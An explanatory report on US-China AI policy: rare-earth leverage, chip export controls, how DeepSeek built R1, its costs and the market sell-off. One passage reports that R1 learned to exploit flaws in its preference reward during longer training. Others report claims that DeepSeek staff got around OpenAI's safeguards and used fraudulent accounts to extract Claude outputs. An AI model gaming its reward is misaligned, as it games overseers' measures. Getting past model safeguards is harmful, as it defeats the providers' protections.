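# Beijing's leverage over US frontier AI policy: DeepSeek and the rare-earth controls

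## What would count as Beijing having leverage over US AI policy?

Two events in China in 2025 were relevant to US policy on artificial intelligence (AI). In January the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering) that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. US technology shares fell sharply a week later. In April the Chinese government restricted exports of several rare earths, a group of metals with many industrial uses, and of magnets that contain them. Over the following months the US government lifted or suspended several limits on technology sales to China, including one on an AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

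The release of DeepSeek's R1 model and China's rare-earth controls may both have changed US frontier AI policy, but not in the same way. That policy covers the government's decisions on who may build, buy or use the most capable AI models and the chips they run on. Leverage is the power to change another government's policy by threatening a loss or offering relief from one, while influence requires neither. If American officials changed their minds about chips because R1 impressed them, DeepSeek influenced them, but Beijing had nothing to bargain with. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it, and no government could have offered to withdraw it. Beijing could bargain with rare-earth magnets because a ministry can stop and restart their export.

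A third possibility is that the timing was a coincidence and Washington would have changed the policy anyway. Beijing had leverage only if the old policy would have stayed without the threat. Nobody can observe that directly, so a claim of leverage has to rest on a plausible mechanism and on any evidence that mechanism would leave.

### How a chokepoint becomes a threat

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of leverage in 1945. Trade benefits both partners, so a government that can interrupt it has power over the other. That power depends on how much the other country gains from the trade and how long it would need to find another supplier or buyer. Interrupting trade also hurts the country that does it, so the threat works best when the trade matters far more to the country being threatened. Hirschman had in mind Germany's trade with the small states of south-eastern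 Europe in the 1930s, where this imbalance was clear. China and the United States are much closer in size, so any imbalance between them has to come from particular goods.

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how such points of imbalance form. It treats the world economy as a set of networks of connected nodes (banks, firms, internet exchanges). New members tend to join where many others already are, because the service is cheaper or more useful there, and over time a few hubs carry most of the traffic. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977; by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Its founders wanted an efficient replacement for the telex, but a government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon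 effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

On this account, a government needs both authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to use it. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, but the European Union had nothing like the US Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when its member states agreed unanimously. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, comes from too many sellers for one government to cut off supply. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) describes the general idea as a position in a network that an actor can exploit for a bargaining advantage.

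Rare earths fit Farrell and Newman's theory imperfectly. They distinguish network power from bilateral dependence, in which one state buys a good from another and has no substitute, and they exclude commodities with many suppliers. A magnet maker gains nothing from using the same refinery as its rivals, so the trade lacks the network effect that built SWIFT. It still resembles a hub because China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths. A carmaker in Michigan that buys its motors from Japan may still depend on a Chinese refinery it has never dealt with.

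American chip controls work by the same mechanism in the other direction. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Washington extended its licensing requirements to firms anywhere in the world that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Each government thus has a chokepoint, and using it gives the other a reason to reduce its dependence. Farrell and Newman describe an early example, in which Washington's decision to cut off ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications firm, appears to have pushed Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips.

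### When a government gives way

Suppose that Beijing threatens to withhold magnets unless Washington drops a chip control. Let C be what dropping the control would cost Washington, in security and politics as well as money. Let L be the loss if the magnets stop, and p the probability that Beijing carries out the threat if Washington refuses. Washington concedes when

C < p × L

The figures in this table are invented and serve only to show how the answer changes.

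| Case | C | p | L | p × L | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap concession | $12bn | 0.5 | $40bn | $20bn | concedes |
| Costlier concession | $25bn | 0.5 | $40bn | $20bn | refuses |
| Stockpile halves the loss | $12bn | 0.5 | $20bn | $10bn | refuses |

Beijing has the same magnets and the same resolve in the top two rows, but in the second it wants something that Washington values more, perhaps a current chip instead of an old one. Washington would then give way only if it put the chance of a stoppage above 62.5%. Leverage is therefore always over a particular policy, and winning a small concession doesn't show that a government could win a large one.

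The concession also has to make a cutoff less likely. If q is the probability that Beijing stops magnet exports even after Washington gives way, the condition becomes C < (p − q) × L. With q at 0.25 in the first row, the right-hand side falls to $10 billion, so Washington refuses. Export licences help Beijing here because officials can grant them in instalments and stop if Washington goes back on its word. Where a restriction is already in force, as it was from April 2025, p is the chance that it stays in force if Washington refuses.

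C can also be zero or negative. A government that already wants to drop a control needs no threat, so the change is a coincidence even if Beijing asked for it. Beijing has leverage only when C is positive and the expected loss exceeds it.

The release of R1 did not change p × L, because DeepSeek threatened nobody, but it could have raised or lowered C. An official who concluded from R1 that chip controls had failed would think the United States had less to lose by relaxing them, while one who concluded that chips were the last thing keeping American laboratories ahead would think it had more to lose. Influence over how Washington values its controls can therefore make a separate threat stronger or weaker.

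The model's main simplification is to treat Washington as a single decision-maker, when the two harms it weighs fall on different people at different times. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* describes China's rare-earth controls as a threat to shut down the American car industry and complicate military production. Those losses would arrive within weeks, and the affected firms would complain directly to the White House. The harm from letting China buy better chips is spread over years and across the whole country, so no one can claim it as their own loss. A president who cares most about the next quarter will therefore give way sooner than a long-run comparison of the two harms would justify.

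### AI chips, US controls and rare earths

Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. Running the finished model is called inference. Both consist largely of simple arithmetic that can be done in parallel, and a graphics processing unit (GPU), the most common kind of AI chip, performs thousands of these operations at once. A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it calculates, exchanges data with neighbouring chips and reads from memory. American regulators have had to address all three speeds, because a manufacturer forced to reduce one can keep the others high.

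An export control forbids sending a good or technology abroad without a government licence. Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, American licensing let firms sell a wide range of products and services to China's chip industry. The first Trump administration then restricted mostly named companies, especially Huawei. The larger change came under President Biden. In September 2022 his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the aim in key technologies was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Arnold & Porter, *US Government Expands Export Controls*, 2022). On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, announced limits on China's ability both to buy and to make certain high-end chips with military uses (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and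 Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022).

The limits covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, cutting the speed of the links between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to stay under the threshold. DeepSeek used the H800. In October 2023 the Bureau changed its measure to include a chip's total processing performance and performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, a version of the H100 with fewer computing cores but fast memory, which suits it to inference. In December 2024 the Bureau added a China-wide control on high-bandwidth memory. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this memory critical for AI applications.

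In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to most of the world. Eighteen partner countries could buy advanced chips freely, most others faced ceilings on total computing power, and applications for China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered the parameters of the most advanced closed models. It took effect on 13 January, but exporters had 120 days from publication to comply with most of it.

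The main rules from October 2022 to January 2025 all tightened controls, and Washington had not treated them as negotiable. The Congressional Research Service reports that former officials objected to the 2025 bargaining partly because the United States had customarily rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate over such controls. But commercial motives were present from early on. CSIS lists continued sales of less advanced technology to China as part of the American approach, which would reduce the revenue American firms lost. A later decision to sell China a weaker chip could therefore have grown out of existing policy, without any influence from Beijing.

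Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in magnets, lasers, coatings and chip-making equipment. Most are not especially scarce in the ground, but their chemistry is so similar that separating them takes long sequences of treatment. The refineries that do this are much harder to replace than the mines. The heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, are scarcer and keep magnets working at high temperatures, as in an electric motor. China has also restricted gallium and germanium, which chipmakers use but which are not rare earths.

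### Four tests

Timing is the easiest test to apply, but also the easiest to misread. A concession should follow the threat soon enough for the threat to be the reason. American chip rules can move fast. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), from the federal audit office, notes that the Bureau issued its 2022 and 2023 rules in a form that it could enforce before public comment closed. A gap of many months therefore needs explaining. But a short gap can have other causes. On 13 May 2025, less than six weeks after the rare-earth restrictions began, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule. Beijing gained, because the rule would have limited Chinese use of data centres in third countries. The dates fit a concession, but the rule's own deadline could also explain the timing, since its 120-day grace period was about to end and companies would have had to start complying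 on 15 May.

Comparing dates also can't account for rules that were never issued, because a decision not to act leaves little that a historian can date. For example, the Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the Bureau held back new controls on China during the 2025 tariff talks.

The second test is what officials said. Officials can explicitly link a concession to a threat, which dates alone cannot do, but both governments have reasons to misrepresent the link. An administration that has given way will prefer to speak of goodwill or good business, and Beijing may want credit for a change it did not cause. Statements that embarrass the speaker are therefore the most useful. Given the earlier refusal to negotiate, an American official's admission that a chip control was part of a trade bargain deserves more weight than a denial would.

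The next step is to consider the best rival explanation, and for chips there are several good ones. Nvidia wanted the sales. Some argued that selling chips to China would keep Chinese firms reliant on American suppliers. Under the August 2025 terms, the US government was to take 15% of the proceeds from certain chip sales. The Council on Foreign Relations credits Beijing's success partly to its closing of the Chinese market to American goods, which set farm states against Washington's demands. If that farm-state pressure explains the outcome, Beijing still had leverage, but from a source other than rare earths.

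Rival causes can also combine. In the invented example, Washington refuses when C is $25 billion. If lobbying by chip companies persuades officials that the true cost is $12 billion, the same threat succeeds. Washington would keep the control if either the threat or the lobbying were missing, so neither can be singled out as the real cause. A rival cause rules out leverage only if it would have produced the same policy at about the same time even with unrestricted magnet exports.

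The last test is whether Washington reversed the policy when the pressure changed. If it restores a control soon after rare-earth supplies become secure, the threat to those supplies probably kept the control off. If the control stays off, that is weaker evidence against leverage, because officials may still expect the threat to return, they may never have wanted the control, or companies that built a business on the new rules may now be defending them.

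All four tests also need to be applied to Beijing's failed requests, because counting only the requests Washington met would overstate Beijing's leverage. For example, China was reportedly pressing for looser controls on high-bandwidth memory in the summer of 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Three parts of frontier AI policy

Chip exports are the part of US AI policy most open to a threat. Beijing has an evident use for the chips, and the Bureau can license exports without a vote in Congress. The two sides can also limit the concession by chip model, customer or year to match the relief on offer. Congress could leave a president with less to offer by writing the Bureau's rules since 2022 into statute. The Congressional Research Service lists this as one option for resisting pressure from both China and industry to weaken the rules.

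Domestic rules for developers, such as duties to test models or report accidents, give Beijing much less to bargain for. It is hard to see why a Chinese negotiator would offer magnet exports in exchange for a change to an American reporting requirement, and Congress, federal agencies and the states share authority over such rules. Chinese progress can still affect these rules through the race framing, the argument that Washington should judge its AI policy chiefly by whether it keeps the United States ahead of China. A strong Chinese model has this influence whether or not anyone in Beijing intends it.

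Agreements between states pose a different difficulty. A joint limit on frontier AI would need China's consent, so Beijing can prevent one by doing nothing. Refusing gives Beijing leverage only if it demands something in return for signing. L is then what Washington expects to lose if both countries go on without limits, which is far harder to estimate than the output a car factory loses when it runs out of magnets.

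## What did DeepSeek-R1 show, and why did markets fall a week later?

To build R1, DeepSeek first trained a general language model, V3, which it released in December 2024. It then taught V3 to reason by giving it problems with known answers and rewarding correct attempts. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and share prices moved little for most of that week. On Monday 27 January, investors sold American chip shares heavily, apparently because of the training cost DeepSeek had reported.

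### How DeepSeek built R1

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design is called a mixture of experts, after the many small sub-networks, or experts, within a layer of the model. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and runs only the best matches, plus any that always run. The computing needed per token therefore depends on the 37 billion parameters in use.

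The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The links between H800s are deliberately slowed, which causes delays in a mixture-of-experts model because a token's experts may sit on different chips. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the delay by writing software that moved data while the chips were calculating. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which need less memory and time than the 16-bit numbers common in training.

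The second stage used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the laboratory's paper on the method, describes questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer could check. A mathematical answer had to match the known result, and code had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning and answer in a fixed format, but the scoring did not depend on how it reasoned.

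DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares several answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and an answer with reward r receives an "advantage" A:

A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose, leaving the format reward aside, that four of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An older algorithm needs a second large network to estimate how good each answer is. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for that network, which saves memory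 and computing.

DeepSeek first applied this method directly to the base version of V3 and called the result R1-Zero. In the peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over earlier steps to check them. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

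To fix this in R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on several thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the improved model to generate about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added some 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned again. In a last round of reinforcement learning, separate networks trained to predict human preferences scored answers that a computer could not check. DeepSeek used these scores only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit flaws in the scoring. R1 was therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning works on checkable problems, but much weaker evidence that it works on tasks such as writing, where Guo and colleagues accept that a dependable reward is hard to construct.

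DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models, including two Llama models from the American company Meta, on the same 800,000 examples. Anyone could download these too, so the technique spread at once to models that DeepSeek had not built. DeepSeek ran the main R1 training on 512 Nvidia H800s, after a pilot on Nvidia's older A100s, so R1 did not show that a Chinese laboratory could do without American chips.

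### R1 beside OpenAI's o1

OpenAI's o1 was the leading reasoning model when R1 appeared. The scores below, from *DeepSeek-R1*, are percentages. The V3 column shows how much the model had improved since the first stage.

| Test | Task | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
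| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA | factual recall | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and came close to it on most programming tests, but was far behind on factual recall. R1 improved most over V3 on tasks where a computer could check the answer quickly. Its score on software repair rose by only seven points, which DeepSeek attributed to slow tests that limited its use of reinforcement learning on that task.

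DeepSeek copied o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the model from mainland China, so the table doesn't show results from one laboratory testing both models under the same conditions. Some outside support came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. On 24 January, R1 tied for first with o1 and a Google model in its rankings, adjusted for the length and formatting of answers.

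The price difference was much larger than any difference in quality. R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, cost $15 and $60. These prices come from *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank. At those prices, 10,000 tokens of reasoning cost about two cents from R1 and 60 cents from o1-preview. Open weights also limited what anyone could charge, since customers who disliked DeepSeek's price could rent chips and run the model themselves.

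These comparisons are now out of date. DeepSeek has newer models, such as V4.1 Flash, one of ten models that *RSI Arena* (2026) tested as AI research agents. By July 2026, other Chinese laboratories had the highest-scoring open-weight models.

### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek published two cost figures, $5.576 million for V3 and $294,000 for R1. It calculated both by multiplying the hours its H800s ran by an assumed rent of $2 an hour.

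| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: making the fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

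The $294,000 does not include V3, which R1 was built on. Together, the final training runs for both models cost $5.87 million in computing. That sum leaves out the A100 pilot for R1 and, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* notes, the earlier research and trial experiments behind V3. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning a cluster between runs. The $2 hourly rent is an assumption, but it matters less than these omissions. At $4 an hour, the sum would be $11.7 million, still small by the standards of the time.

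For comparison, Taboga cites the Stanford AI Index, which estimated the cost of training compute at about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Like the V3 figure, these estimates cover training compute, so they make a fairer comparison than a company's whole AI budget. By these estimates, V3 cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much. The *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written in the weeks after the release, repeated an even lower ratio of one fiftieth. Even the Stanford estimates somewhat overstate DeepSeek's cost advantage, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year.

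DeepSeek supplied most of the evidence for its efficiency, and Taboga notes that later analyses cast doubt on its claims. Other companies may also have borne part of the true cost. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but it denies deliberately adding such material in the last phase of V3's main training. In February 2026, the American laboratory Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract training material from its Claude models on an industrial scale. Nobody has adjudicated the accusation, and it does not establish how R1 was trained a year earlier.

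### From release to sell-off

The $5.576 million cost figure for V3 had been public since December, so it cannot on its own explain why prices fell on 27 January. DeepSeek disclosed the $294,000 figure only later, so that cannot explain the fall either. R1 gave investors a reason to care about the V3 figure, because a model built on V3 now appeared to match o1.

That news took several days to spread. Huynh, Tian and Rodríguez (2026), in *Group Dynamics of Engagement with AI Topics on Bluesky*, counted posts about DeepSeek in 17 communities on the social network Bluesky. Discussion rose slightly after 20 January in the groups closest to the technology, such as AI researchers and computer scientists. Groups further from the technology posted little about DeepSeek until 27 January. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US App Store, and independent assessments of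 the model had circulated.

On the 27th, Nvidia's shares closed 17% below their Friday price, and the company lost roughly $590 billion in market value. Discussion in most of the Bluesky groups peaked a day or two later, so much of the public attention came too late to have caused the sell-off and was probably a response to it.

The losses fell mainly on companies that supply computing. The SOX, an index of semiconductor companies, fell 9.1%, while the S&P 500, which tracks large American companies, fell 1.5%. Microsoft lost 2.1% and Alphabet, Google's parent, lost 4.2%, but Amazon gained 0.2% and Meta gained 1.9%. All four buy AI chips in large quantities and might benefit if each unit of AI work needed fewer of them. According to the market commentary that Taboga cites, investors reasoned that if a laboratory could train and run a frontier model for a small fraction of the expected cost,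 forecasts of chip sales and the capital-spending plans based on them were too high.

### A second Chinese release: Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, offers a partial test of this explanation. Released on 16 July 2026, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model also scored close to the best American systems. Unlike R1, it was not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. K3 also wrote unusually long answers, so running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the cost claim caused the January losses, chip companies' shares should have fallen less after K3's release.

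| | DeepSeek-R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |

The S&P 500 fell by the same amount after R1 and K3, but the heaviest losses were Nvidia's after R1 and those of two Chinese laboratories, Zhipu and MiniMax, after K3. Both laboratories sold models similar to K3, and Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until K3's release. Taboga therefore interprets R1 as news about how much computing AI needs, and K3 as news that customers had one more credible supplier at existing prices. Alibaba and Tencent, which make AI models but also have large businesses outside AI, lost only 0.7% and 1.3% in July.

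These percentages are unadjusted returns, so they don't measure the effect of either release. An event study would normally subtract the return a share would probably have had anyway. If Nvidia usually moves twice as far as the S&P 500 (an assumption for illustration), the market's 1.5% fall would account for three percentage points of Nvidia's 17% fall, leaving 14. Even that remainder would include the effect of any other Nvidia news that day. Both periods fell in earnings season, and in July investors were also reassessing chip shares generally and reacting to renewed escalation of the US-Iran war. Such events could have deepened or partly offset the losses, so Taboga does not treat the declines even as upper limits on the effect of a release. The periods also differ in length, with one trading day for R1 and two for K3, and he chose them with the help of market commentary written afterwards.

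The pattern of gains and losses suggests that investors were reacting to R1's cost, since general bad news would explain it less well. The way markets usually respond to new models also supports this explanation. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked companies by how closely their share prices followed growth in AI use. Around releases by frontier laboratories, the companies most exposed to AI use outperformed the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. A more capable model is usually good news for such companies, so something else must have contributed to the fall in January 2025, and R1's low cost is the obvious candidate.

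### Did cheaper models reduce demand for chips?

The computing that AI requires is the number of tokens processed multiplied by the computing needed per token. If the computing per token falls by 90%, demand for chips falls too, unless people use at least ten times as many tokens. Investors who sold Nvidia were in effect betting that use would not grow enough to offset the efficiency gain.

So far, the investors who sold in January 2025 appear to have been wrong to fear that companies building data centres would cut their orders. Nvidia's revenue rose 86%, from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Most of what Nvidia sells is equipment for data centres, so its revenue comes largely from its customers' capital spending.

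Figures for AI use support the same conclusion. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of different models, weekly traffic grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in the week of R1's release to 58 trillion in July 2026, by Taboga's estimate. Closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% of that traffic to 23% as cheap open-weight models took a larger share, but total traffic grew so much that use of those closed models still rose nearly fortyfold. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI tokens, however, and Borri and colleagues warn that developers are probably over-represented among its users. Some of its growth may also come from customers who previously bought from the laboratories directly.

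Taboga describes the outcome as an example of the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal consumption. The figures don't establish this. Chip demand rose after models became cheaper, but it might have risen just as fast without R1. Over the same period, customers began using AI agents, which work through a task in many steps and call on other software. Borri and colleagues report that such requests grew from almost none of OpenRouter's tokens in 2024 to about half by April 2026. The figures rule out the prediction that demand would shrink, but R1 could still have made Nvidia's sales lower than they would otherwise have been.

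That prediction was also open to doubt in January 2025. R1's method improves answers by having the model write more tokens before answering, so each hard question takes more computing to answer, even if the model was cheap to train. A laboratory that copied DeepSeek would save on training but might then spend more on inference, the work Nvidia had designed the H20 for.

Moonshot's experience suggests that frontier AI still needs many chips even after R1, which gives Beijing a reason to bargain for American ones. Soon after Moonshot released K3, demand exceeded its capacity to run the model, and it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers.

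## How did DeepSeek change the argument in Washington?

The idea of an AI race with China was well established in Washington before DeepSeek released R1. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress*. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental task. The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a top defence priority rating for the supplies the programme would need. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

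The USCC proposed this even though it judged, in its technology chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that the United States and its partners had the better chips. It called the two countries "neck-and-neck" only across emerging technologies as a whole, which included batteries, where China was well ahead.

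President Trump's first decisions on AI also owed little to R1. On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, he revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. The next day he announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. On 23 January he signed an order that made American dominance in AI official policy and gave his staff 180 days to write an action plan. All three decisions came before the sell-off of 27 January, and Stargate must have been planned before R1's release. R1 therefore can't explain the goal of dominance, the heavy spending or the preference for light regulation.

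### A smaller lead

Trump responded to DeepSeek in a speech to House Republicans on the day of the sell-off. According to Fortune, he called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industries and said they needed to concentrate on winning. He also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive" and said he hoped American companies would find the same method instead of spending billions. He proposed no new chip controls or laws in the remarks Fortune reported.

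R1 had a clearer effect on estimates of the American lead. Days after the sell-off, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the chip rules in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. Greg Allen's testimony to a House subcommittee, *DeepSeek*, compared the January models to the best American ones of summer 2024, which implies a gap of roughly six months. In April, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party opened its report *DeepSeek Unmasked* by quoting an unnamed American AI executive, who put the lead at about three months and dismissed claims of 18 months. None of these figures is a measurement, and no method was given for the three-month estimate.

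Companies then cited the smaller lead to argue for policies they already wanted. In its March 2025 proposals to the White House for the action plan, OpenAI (2025) conceded that R1 was at best level with several American models, but argued that it showed the American lead was narrowing. OpenAI asked Washington to override state AI laws, partly because states could enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. State legislators had introduced 781 AI bills that year. OpenAI also wanted legal protection for training on copyrighted material, which it expected Chinese laboratories to use anyway, and looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries under the AI Diffusion Rule.

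OpenAI acknowledged that most of these proposals came from its *Economic Blueprint*, first published a week before R1's release. DeepSeek gave the company a new argument for requests it had already made. Anthropic also raised concerns about R1 in its own submission to the government, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek*.

The USCC didn't need to change its argument either. In February 2025, Axios (2025) interviewed two commissioners about the AGI programme and found broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China and little interest in regulating AI companies. But a later list of the commission's recommendations had a different order. Lokmat Times' *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* describes a list with a proposed agency for export controls and sanctions at the top and the technology race in a classified annex.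 R1 may have contributed to that shift from building faster to enforcing controls, but the commissioners gave the broader reason that China and Russia were both evading American rules.

### New targets: copied models and open weights

DeepSeek added two subjects to the debate. The first was distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House committee judged it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had done this with American models in breach of their terms of service. The committee relied mainly on evidence from American companies, including a letter in which OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had got around its safeguards to extract reasoning. OpenAI was well placed to see suspicious use of its accounts, but it was also a competitor asking for government help.

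The committee wanted a federal agency to develop security standards against distillation, and it asked for a ban on Chinese models in federal procurement. Unlike a chip control, the first proposal was meant to protect what a model produces. Distillation remained a concern after the excitement over R1 faded. In April 2026 Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, told the same committee that Chinese distillation had become more common and more sophisticated since DeepSeek. He also noted that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence of distillation than it sounds, because V3 could have learned to do so from ChatGPT answers in its web data.

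The other new subject was the value of open-weight models. Washington was not about to restrict them in January 2025, since the Diffusion Rule covered only the parameters of closed models. But critics had long objected that open release would hand American work to China. That objection became much weaker once a Chinese laboratory was giving away a model close to the frontier. The new worry was that developers around the world would build on Chinese models because they were free. The House committee described cheap open models as a Chinese strategy to capture market share, and OpenAI wanted American open models to be readily available in partner countries.

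The White House took up this concern in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan argued that open models could become global standards in business and research and so had geostrategic value. It left the decision to release a model with the developer but promised federal support. It also told government evaluators to examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with the Communist Party's positions. These passages are the clearest sign of DeepSeek's influence on official policy, though the section on open models does not cite a Chinese release as a reason. The plan's approach to state laws was closer to what OpenAI had requested before R1, since it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money.

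### Did R1 show that chip controls had failed?

Opponents of the controls and people who wanted to tighten them both cited R1. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) reported both arguments on the day of the sell-off. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, had argued that DeepSeek's efficiency was a direct response to the restrictions, so Washington had accidentally spurred Chinese innovation. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, replied that even an efficient lab does better with more chips, because it can run more experiments and have its model attempt each question more times.

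Zhang was at least partly right about the engineering. DeepSeek's software for hiding the delays between chips was most useful on the H800, whose links had been slowed. Allen cites this fit between the software and the chip as strong evidence that DeepSeek did use H800s. But the slower links could still have set DeepSeek back even though the workaround succeeded, because the same engineers could have worked on something else.

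Amodei also doubted that V3 was exceptionally efficient. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was already falling about fourfold a year. V3 appeared about a year after the American models he compared it with, and he thought it was weaker by an amount that would halve the training cost again. On the existing trend, it should therefore have cost about an eighth as much as they did. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million would then imply a cost of about $45 million for an American model, and Amodei put the cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. If he was right, the controls were not needed to explain V3's low cost. But the fourfold rate and the quality comparison were his own guesses, and his company competes with DeepSeek.

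The mix of chips in DeepSeek's supply is more informative than its training cost. The consultancy SemiAnalysis published the estimates below, which both Allen and the House committee cite.

| Chip | Estimated number | When Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until 2022 |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | until April 2025 |
| H100 | 10,000 | never |

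On these figures, DeepSeek could have bought five-sixths of its chips legally. The committee complained that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export. That is consistent with the table, but it obscures that many were legal when Nvidia sold them. Only the H100s would have required smuggling. SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, while Nvidia said that DeepSeek had complied with the rules. DeepSeek had mentioned only A100s and H800s, but as Allen points out, it would have had good reason to conceal any H100s, because disclosing them would have meant admitting a violation of American law.

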